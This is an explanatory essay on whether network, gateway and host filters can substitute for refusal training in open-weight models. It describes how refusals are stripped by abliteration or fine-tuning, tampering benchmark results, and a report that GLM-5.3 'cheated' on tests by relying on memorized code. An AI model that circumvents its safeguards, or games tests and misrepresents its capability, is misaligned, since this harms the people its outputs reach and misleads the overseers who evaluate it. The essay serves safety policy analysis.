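# Can network and gateway filters make up for missing refusal training in open-weight AI models?

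## Open-weight models, refusal training and the places a filter can sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Before release, most developers put these models through refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training, and some models are released with little of it. Protection then has to come from outside the model, through a filter run by a hosting company, a school's web gateway, an internet provider, or the spam filter of the person a scammer hopes to fool. These outer filters inspect or block traffic to, from or about a model. How far they can make up for missing refusal training depends a good deal on where they sit, because each can inspect only part of the traffic.

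### What refusal training adds, and how a model comes to lack it

A language model is a very large network of simple units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) compares weights to knobs and dials in a machine, which training adjusts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal from this material but has not been trained in how to respond to requests. In post-training, developers give the model worked examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters prefer.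 When the request is for a bomb recipe, the preferred output is a refusal.

Refusal training therefore comes late, and it changes behaviour more than knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to make a toxin may still hold the explanation in its weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this into a measure. They multiply two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

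The score is a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. Accuracy is the share of right answers on multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons-related knowledge, and the compliance rate is how often the model goes along with openly harmful requests. A hypothetical model that gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.035. If someone removes the refusals and it complies with 95%, it scores 0.665, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the safety gap. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, across sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened as the models grew. The score is only a proxy, because it combines averages from two sets of questions and doesn't measure whether the model would answer any particular dangerous question correctly.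 But it makes sense that the gap grows with size, since a larger model contains more knowledge that refusals would otherwise withhold.

Some models lack refusals when they are released. Base models have had no refusal training, and some chat models have had little. Others lose their refusals later, when someone trains them further, which is called fine-tuning. This may be done to remove the refusals, or for a harmless purpose that weakens them by accident. Someone can also edit the weights directly to suppress refusal while leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged, which users call abliteration. The term "refusal-free model" covers all of these cases.

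As a separate safeguard, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. If a model never learned how to make a toxin, refusals and filters are much less necessary on that subject.

### How easily the refusals come off

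In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of well-known models. According to The Irish Times' reprint of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had declined to do. A version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed produced code for stealing credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The tool's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the guardrails from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

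A newspaper test like this is good evidence that removing a model's refusals takes little time and equipment. It is weaker evidence of how well the model works afterwards, because crude tampering can damage a model so badly that it is of little use to a criminal, even if it agrees to every request.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) controlled for that in *TamperBench*. The team, led from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each pairing of model and kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

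All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74. The ordinary models of seven to eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before any attack, so there was not much refusal to remove. The condition about keeping ability mattered, because without it one attack on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Five of the 21 models had received extra training designed to make refusals survive tampering, but it helped very little. The method with the clearest effect lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, so the many companies that adapt an open model to their own business may weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

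The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, uses the word "leading" generously. None of the 21 models had more than about eight billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is roughly fifteen times as large. Hossain and colleagues did run a few trials on larger models, though, and found no sign that size offers protection. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88, and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

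For people who hold the weights, then, refusals work like a default setting that affects only those who leave it in place. Users don't have to remove the refusals themselves, since thousands of altered copies are already online.

### One request, from the keyboard to its effect

Suppose an office worker wants to trick a bank's customers out of their passwords and picks a model that doesn't refuse to write a convincing email in the bank's name. In hosted use, the model runs on someone else's servers and the worker reaches it over the internet. In local use, it runs on hardware the worker controls and needs no outside traffic. The filters on the request are very different in the two cases, and there are more of them in hosted use.

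**The model repository.** Before anyone can run the model, someone has to download the weights, usually from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The repository's staff can see the file, its description and the account that uploaded it, but not users' prompts. They can delete a model or restrict access to it, which Bengio and colleagues think puts a significant barrier in front of many casual wrongdoers. However, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

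Deletion also does not affect existing copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases of 2025. When an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people had already downloaded the weights.

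**The gateway.** When the worker types the request into a browser on a company computer, it often goes first to a gateway, such as a proxy. This is a server that an organisation's traffic must pass through, where the organisation can read, log or block it. Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts a page's contents and full address so that nothing between the browser and the website can read them. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) explains that this leaves a filter with two options. It can block by cruder signs, such as the server's numerical address, or the organisation can install a certificate on its computers that makes them trust the gateway. The browser then accepts the gateway as the website, and the gateway makes its own connection to the real website, decrypting the traffic and encrypting it again before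 passing it on.

With such a certificate, the gateway can read the worker's whole prompt in plain text. It can check the text against a list of forbidden words or pass it to a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks prompts or answers it classifies as harmful. An employer or a school can set this up on the machines it manages, but not on a worker's own phone using a mobile connection.

**The internet provider.** Beyond the office, the traffic crosses an internet provider's network. The provider has no certificate on the worker's computer, so it cannot read the contents of an encrypted connection, but it can still block by domain name. *SSAC has published SAC127*, ICANN's summary for non-specialists, explains that the domain name system translates readable names such as example.com into the IP addresses that computers use. A browser sends its request to a server called a resolver, which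 the provider often runs. *DNS Blocking Revisited* (Aaron, 2026) describes how a resolver can block a site by answering that the name does not exist, by giving the address of another page, such as a warning notice, or by not answering. The site stays online, and the block affects only people who use that resolver. A provider that blocked a model repository's whole domain to keep out refusal-free models would also cut its customers off from every other model there.

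With IP address blocking, the provider drops all traffic to a particular numerical address. This does not depend on the DNS lookup, so switching to another resolver does not help the user. However, many websites can share one address, so the block can also cut off sites it was not aimed at.

A filter can be more exact if it reads the server name. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally names the site in plain text, so that a machine serving many sites can answer for the right one. Network equipment can read that name and cut the connection. But the plain-text name is beginning to disappear. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), published in March, sets out a standard under which the browser encrypts the real name with the site operator's public key and sends an innocuous name unencrypted. Rescorla and colleagues note that an unencrypted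 DNS lookup or a visible IP address may still reveal the site.

None of these techniques lets the provider read any of the prompt. The provider can block a website known for offering refusal-free models, but it can't tell whether a customer on that site is asking for a fraudulent email or a sonnet. It also can't see which file a customer is downloading from a repository, because that part of the address is encrypted.

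The prompt must be readable on the host's servers for the model to process it. The host can therefore see the prompt, the answer, the account that sent the prompt and, if it keeps records, that account's earlier prompts. No other point on the route gives as full a view. A guard model here can check the prompt before it reaches the main model and the answer before it reaches the user, and it works the same way whether or not the main model still refuses any requests. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but note that they take extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

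Any filter that sorts by content will make two kinds of mistake. Its underblocking rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its overblocking rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. How many mistakes of each kind it makes also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before filtering. If one request in a thousand is harmful and a filter blocks 1% of the harmless ones, then out of 100,000 requests it will block 999 by mistake and at most 100 correctly.

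The host also has to want a filter, and some companies compete by offering fewer restrictions. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto that removed many of the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. The company promotes its AI as the kind that "doesn't say no".

Filters can also sit in the systems that a model's output reaches. When the worker sends the phishing email to several thousand people, their mail providers can't see the model or the prompt, but they can judge the message by its sender, links and text. If a customer is taken in, the bank sees a login attempt with the right password from an unfamiliar place, and may stop it by asking for a second proof of identity. Firms that make DNA to order can likewise screen the sequences that customers request.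 These checks can catch a harmful act no matter which model, if any, helped with it, but only if the act passes through a system that somebody is guarding.

If the model runs on the worker's own laptop, the prompt and the answer never leave the machine. The gateway, the home internet provider and the host have nothing to inspect, and the model's developer cannot know what anyone asks. The provider may have noticed a large download from a repository some weeks earlier. The repository could have intervened before the request, and the mail filter and the bank may still be able to intervene after it. A developer can package a guard model with the weights. Casper and colleagues think such tools are well worth releasing, but call them "trivial" to disable for a user who has the model.

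### What "compensate" can mean

People who argue about whether outer filters can make up for missing refusal training often apply different tests, and switching between those tests makes the argument easy to win.

One test covers only users of hosted services. It compares a service running a model with its refusals intact to one running a refusal-free model behind a guard model. The filter makes up for the missing refusal training if users of the guarded service get no more harmful help and no more needless refusals than users of the other. Refusal training is a meaningful standard here because customers of a hosted service normally can't access the weights, so they can't edit the refusals away and have to get around them with clever prompts. Those prompts sometimes work, so the filter doesn't need to be perfect to match refusal training.

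The test is much harsher if outer filters must do what refusal training was supposed to do for everyone who can obtain the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues say that content filters cannot constrain people with direct access to the model. *TamperBench* found that refusal training also failed against these people in every model it tested. Both safeguards fail against somebody determined, so refusal training is a weak standard to hold a filter to. They differ in their effect on the casual user. Refusals trained into the weights come with every unaltered copy, so they still apply to someone who downloads a model and never thinks of changing it, whereas a filter on a company's server does not come with the download.

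The remaining test ignores refusals and asks whether total harm, over all users and all routes, falls to a level that people can tolerate. A spam filter that stops the worker's email counts in full, even though the model did everything the worker asked. Two more quantities matter for this test. Coverage is the share of harmful use that starts on a route where a filter stands. The circumvention rate is the share of people facing a filter who move to an unfiltered route. If those people make as many harmful requests as everybody else, and nobody succeeds by simply trying again, then

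share of harmful use stopped = coverage × (1 − circumvention rate) × (1 − underblocking rate)

With illustrative rates of 60% for coverage, 25% for circumvention and 10% for underblocking, filters stop about 40% of harmful use. A guard model with no underblocking would raise that only to 45%, because most of the harmful use that gets through never reaches a filter. Whether 40% is tolerable depends on the harm. It would be a welcome cut in bank fraud, but it would leave most of the danger from help with biological weapons, where a single success could kill a great many people.

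## The view that safety belongs in the deployer's filter

Some developers leave refusal training out on purpose. They think the deployer, meaning whoever builds a service on a model, should decide what it may answer and enforce that decision with a filter. They see a model without refusals as a component for the deployer to finish, and they think it is a mistake to train one set of refusals into the weights for every user.

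### Models for someone else to restrain

Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models* (2023), gave four reasons for publishing chat models without refusals. Many open models of the time had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, so they carried over OpenAI's judgement about what to decline. Hartford thought people of other countries, parties and religions should be able to choose differently. He also complained that refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and he argued from ownership: "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want." The reason most relevant here is the fourth, which he called composability: he argued that anyone who wants to design their own limits needs to start with a model that doesn't already have someone else's.

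Hartford thought it plainly good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he later left that job to deployers. On the model card, or description page, of dphn's *dolphin-2.2-70b*, he warned that the model would comply even with unethical requests and advised deployers to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service". For a later release, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, he and his collaborators recommended setting the limits in the system prompt, a text that the deployer places ahead of the user's messages. A system prompt is weaker than a separate filter because it works only as far as the model follows it. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes another open-weight family, similarly favors guardrails "at the larger system levels, rather than on the models themselves".

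The French company Mistral AI took much the same position with less explanation. On the release page for *Mistral 7B* (2023), it described the chat version as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism" and looked to the community for help with guardrails. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, Mistral AI added the statement about moderation only after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, had publicised the model's answers to harmful questions. Röttger objected that the company had either run no safety tests or not published the results, and that it should have said from the start if it meant to release an unmoderated model. His objection holds even if all the safety belongs in the filter, because a deployer who doesn't know that refusals are missing has no reason to make up for them. Just over a year later, the company released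 its own filter, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), which sorts text into nine categories.

Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up, sells refusal-free models with a policy gateway under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." On its homepage, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company says the gateway applies the customer's rules to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request.

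### Context that a model cannot see

Engineers in older fields assess safety in a particular setting. They judge a self-driving car, for instance, for certain roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast this with work on large language models, where researchers usually ask whether a model will explain how to make a bomb but not where people will use the model.

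In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use the contrast to make an argument about misuse. Their main example is close to the office worker's fraudulent bank email. A phishing email can look like any other email with a deadline and a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model that refused to write anything usable for phishing would have to refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. They make the same point about disinformation, since someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

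Suppose a hospital's security analyst and a fourteen-year-old on a school laptop ask, in the same words, how ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, spreads between computers. A model given only the question must treat them alike and will probably serve one of them badly. The hospital's filter can allow the question from the security team's accounts and record it. The school's filter can block it or allow it only for a computing class.

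The filter does better in this example because it has information about the account. A guard model given only the same sentence would have no more to go on than the main model. The deployer could also give the account information to the main model. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI describes training its open-weight models to handle separate system and developer messages, so that hosts and the companies building on the models can each control guardrails at their own level. An attacker who runs the model can write those messages too. But for an honest deployer, the need for context is a reason to supply it to the filter or the main model, and only partly a reason to remove the refusals.

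Narayanan and Kapoor also mainly favour defences other than prompt filters, and think the best ones against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They make an exception to their rule for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, which they want models to refuse to make. They first listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether somebody consented. Even so, they accept that refusing all nude images may be a reasonable trade-off, while refusing all emails would not be. Abliteration also keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

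The argument from context is weaker when a request's wording makes its purpose clear. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, cites a TechCrunch test in which Abliteration's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in the Chrome browser. A security team might have permission to test its own staff with such code, but most people have no good reason to ask for it, so refusing by default would inconvenience few people. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues along similar lines for deciding separately whether each safeguard belongs in the model or in the system around it.

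External control is most convincing when the deployer gives the model a narrow job. Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Its user can't get a recipe for nerve gas from it, however capable the model is. Similarly, if a hospital gives a chatbot no means of ordering drugs, no prompt can make it order them. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends hard limits of this kind because training and prompting "remain statistical", meaning that they make bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out. The same is true of a guard model, which is also a trained classifier. A service that has to answer open-ended questions can't restrict its outputs to a fixed list as Snover's system does.

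### A hospital, a school and a security team

Organisations would want different answers even with perfect knowledge of who is asking. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made filter rules on six subjects, including dangerous challenges, age-restricted goods, and harmful body ideals and behaviours. A school could adopt all six, but a hospital that applied them to its doctors might block questions about treating an eating disorder. A security firm would need rules about malicious code that neither the school nor the hospital would accept. OpenAI advises companies to adapt the rules because companies are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products.

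Filter makers have built this flexibility into their products. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* documentation describes a threshold between 0 and 1 that customers can set for each category of content, with 1 turning the category off. A deployer can therefore be strict about one subject and relaxed about another without changing the model.

Whether this calls for a model without refusals depends on the deployer. A filter can block answers but can't supply one the model refuses to give. This is the strongest form of Hartford's composability argument. If the hospital's analyst needs to see how a piece of ransomware works, a permissive filter doesn't help when the model refuses, and defenders do complain of such refusals from closed models. The school wants fewer answers than the model would give, so it can add its filter to a model with refusals and lose very little. If the filter misses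 a dangerous question, the model may still refuse to answer it.

Pupils are also among the users for whom refusal training works best. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an earlier essay on the site that published Narayanan and Kapoor's, argues that the strength of such training is protecting everyday users from unintended harms. A school that replaced it with a filter would give up a safeguard suited to most of its users.

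The companies that sell or publish filters mostly recommend using them together with refusal training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of an open-weight guard model, describes filters as layers on top of models that OpenAI has trained to respond safely. Cisco, which sells the filtering product AI Defense, tells customers to consider how a model's developer trained it for safety and then add controls around it. In Cisco's tests, 7% of single-prompt attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded, against 61% of attacks spread over several exchanges, which is a reason not to depend on refusals alone. Cisco adds that real deployments with filters would probably do much better, but it has a commercial interest in that claim and its tests included no filters.

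### Changing the rules without retraining

If a dangerous dare spreads among pupils one weekend, the school's technician can edit the school's filter on Monday morning. To teach a model to refuse questions about the dare, a developer would have to retrain it and check that nothing else had changed. With an open-weight model, the correction would then reach only those who chose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

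How easy that is depends on the filter. A conventional guard model is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It never receives the written policy behind the labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy in plain language along with the text to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The technician could add a paragraph about the dare, run the filter over last week's questions and read its reasoning for each question it flagged before turning the new rule on.

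OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons through a policy, and that such reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing. To reduce this load, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the material that needs a closer look. A school is more likely to buy such a system than to build one, and will then depend on the seller to keep it working.

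Another advantage of a filter on a server is that it can keep records. One question about ransomware proves little, but forty questions in a week about getting into the school's network would give a teacher reason for concern. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of review far easier than training a model to judge each request correctly, because the reviewer has the account's whole history and sometimes evidence of an actual attack. Such review is possible only if somebody keeps the history. Abliteration's homepage advertises "zero retention by default", which would appeal to hospitals worried about patient records but also to criminals. Customers who pay for its *Policy Gateway*, from $300 a month, get audit logs that the company says it keeps for 30 days.

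### Who answers for the filter

There is a good practical case for making deployers responsible when they are schools, hospitals or companies with a reputation to lose. If a tutoring app on a school's laptops tells a pupil how to do something dangerous, the parents know to complain to the school, which can change the filter or cancel the contract. The developer of the underlying model may be in another country and unaware that the app exists.

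Leaving safety to the deployer's filter works less well when someone uses a model at home, because the deployer and the user are the same person and nobody else can stop the misuse beforehand. Hartford held users responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. Holding them responsible here means punishing them afterwards, if someone traces the harm to them.

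Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy." They suggest first requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also think developers, who profit from good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of bad ones, but they see no legal way to make developers pay. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, expresses much more concern about the release of open-weight models, which it treats as potentially catastrophic and irreversible, but it also calls for obligations that extend to the companies running them.

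### A willing deployer and users who stay

All of these arguments assume that the deployer wants a filter. Hartford advised deployers to add an alignment layer, but nothing in the weights stops them from ignoring that advice. The page for Dolphin 3.0 has shown 92,782 downloads in a month, but it doesn't show how many of those copies were put behind a filter. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, warns in its *Dolphin Llama 3 70B* listing that the model "requires an external alignment layer for ethical use", but doesn't specify who will add one. Abliteration's *Policy Gateway* applies only to requests that the customer sends to a special address with a policy attached, so a fraudster can buy access to the model and leave the gateway out.

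The arguments also depend on users staying behind the filter. The hospital's analyst has little reason to avoid it, because it allows the questions the job requires. Other employees may find it slow or too strict. In an *Intelligence Alert*, the law firm Akerman warns companies about staff who use open-weight models outside approved channels. The pupil whose ransomware question the school blocked can ask it again on a phone, or at home on a laptop running Dolphin.

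## The view that filters cannot bind people who hold the weights

A pupil who switches to Dolphin at home avoids the school's filter without having to defeat it. Many AI safety researchers think the same applies to anyone with a copy of a model, and that a developer who relies on outer filters therefore provides no safety for people who download the weights. In defining their subject, Casper and colleagues count a technique as a distinctive safeguard for open-weight models only if users can't trivially disable it, and they give filters on harmful outputs as an example that fails this test.

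Proponents of this view argue that a network or gateway filter works only if its operator controls the route between the user and the model, and that anyone who downloads the weights controls that route. They add that the people most worth stopping have the most reason to download the weights. They also argue that nobody can undo a release, so a developer who misjudges the danger can't correct the mistake.

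### Logic, hardware and motive

A filter can't block a prompt that never reaches it, however accurate it is, so network and gateway filters cover none of the prompts people send to a model on their own machine. This limit applies only to filters between the user and the model, not to later checks, such as those a bank runs at login.

Whether a downloader controls the route to the model depends on hardware. Someone running a small model on a laptop plainly does. People who need to rent machines for a larger model normally choose what software to run, but the rental company could set conditions.

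The premise about motive is also empirical, and it needs more evidence than the others. Someone planning a fraud has an obvious reason to avoid a host that can read prompts and close accounts. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, opposes restrictions on both open and closed models, but he also expects attackers to make little use of closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. That expectation also supports his argument that restricting closed models mainly deprives defenders.

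The best evidence comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosts have strong reasons to look for such material, so this is what we would expect if the premise were true. There is less evidence on text models. Researchers have found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but their existence doesn't show how many criminals use them. Saxe points out that AI capable of deceiving people has been widely available for a few years, yet attackers haven't completely changed how they work. People with a reason to download a model may lack the patience or skill to use it well.

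This premise matters a lot because a filter can stop most of the people who would misuse a model and still stop little of the harm. Suppose that 90 out of 100 such people would each do one unit of harm and the other ten would each do 50. A filter that stops just the first 90 has stopped 90% of the people but only 90 of 590 units of harm, or about 15%. These numbers are invented, but a circumvention rate averaged over everybody would likewise fail to show the difference between the share of people stopped and the share of harm stopped.

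The claim that nobody can undo a release is also empirical, though few people dispute it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and the company could not recall it. The second International AI Safety Report adds that people can use such models outside monitored environments, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. How useful the copies are to an attacker can still change after release. Once a software company has fixed a flaw, a model that can exploit it is less dangerous to anyone who installs the fix, but instructions for growing a pathogen don't go out of date in this way.

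Filters placed around a model therefore cannot bind people who hold its weights, at least if they have the hardware to run it. How much harm those people could do depends on how capable the downloadable models are.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that the start-up Abliteration altered, is now the most debated case. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights while it tested the model for two more weeks, and gave access only to selected security partners. It published the weights on 28 August. Z.ai wrote on the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploitation (turning a flaw into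 a working attack).

According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the weights.

A month later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because of its skill at building attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. One test asked for a complete attack on a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, of 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3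 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, had scored zero.

Both models failed far more often than they succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

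GLM-5.3 refuses blunt requests for help with an attack. Fasano and colleagues tested three simple ways around its safeguards in simulated settings. Wording alone, which a customer of a hosted service could also try, worked least often, at 64%. Using a copy that Anthropic had edited to remove its refusals worked most often, at 100%. That copy refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions. Vonk reports that altered copies were online within days of the release.

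Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But by Vonk's account, Anthropic could try only the wording attack on Claude as its customers use it, because the other two attacks need a kind of access that the company doesn't sell. Most of the contrast therefore comes from who controls the model, and it shows little about which company did better refusal training. The contrast is good evidence for the argument about routes but weaker evidence that Z.ai was careless.

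A test by the security firm Irregular suggests that some attackers wouldn't need to alter the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular tested the official release on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each a chain of steps through a simulated network. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

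Pogorelec also reports that in a separate test, where Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Memorizing the original code can help a model detect what has been changed. That would help less with a company's private software, which probably wasn't in its training data, so the test may overstate the model's skill at finding flaws there.

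### A competitor's warning

Vonk points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments come to see downloadable models as dangerous. Vonk also notes that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Anthropic's concern may be both sincere and commercially useful. Other people have also tested the model, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's tests alone.

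The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Vonk, CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the V8 test, and the best American model scored 100%. On another test of exploitation, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

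Those gaps look much wider than Anthropic's 50 against 56, partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success. The two organisations also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. A model that roughly matches April's best in August is about four months behind, so CAISI's figures mostly support Anthropic's.

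Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Its earlier estimate, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, was six to ten months. A company that keeps its weights private and filters every request can therefore keep an ability out of general circulation for months, until somebody else publishes a model that has it. Defenders can still make good use of that time. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

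### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered the warnings on 6 October in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He objected to the assumption that great harm would follow once people had the weights, but didn't claim that filters could restrain those people. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of what was already happening rather than a sudden jump.

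Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language account of the dispute, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by that date. Lambert's evidence counts against the most alarming forecasts, because a wave of attacks that crippled public services would have been visible even if nobody could name the model behind it. It is weaker evidence against a forecast of more frequent ordinary crime, because a month is a short time in which to plan an attack, carry it out and have someone investigate it. Attackers who run a model locally to avoid filters also leave no prompts on a host's server, so investigators may never learn which model they used, or whether they used one.

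Lambert returned to the subject at the end of the month, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected a costly period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that.

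It is hard to know how much of this to blame on open-weight models. Disclosures differ from attacks and often mean that somebody is already working on a fix. Closed models also find flaws. Lambert mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance too, but he thinks an industry with a long history of thefts is a poor guide to new dangers. The FBI later blamed North Korea for the theft, The Record reported in November. None of this shows whether GLM-5.3 played a part in the month's events.

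Lambert's better argument is that an attacker who has found a flaw must still take several steps to harm anyone. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker with such a page still has to get people to visit it before the flaw is fixed, and then find something worth stealing. Saxe thinks defenders can beat attackers because they outnumber them, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it.

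All of that depends on having something to repair. Software companies can send out a fix in days, though many customers are slow to install it. Nobody can make people immune to a new virus that quickly. Someone who accepts everything Lambert says about hacking may therefore still want to keep certain biological knowledge out of models that anyone can download.

### Leaving the knowledge out

People who hold this view mostly don't want to end the release of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues value them for research and for spreading power more widely. They would like developers to give partial access before a full release, test models on the assumption that users will tamper with them, and develop ways of tracing altered copies. But their main hope for limiting what someone can do with a copy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because switching off a safeguard can't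 restore knowledge the model never learned.

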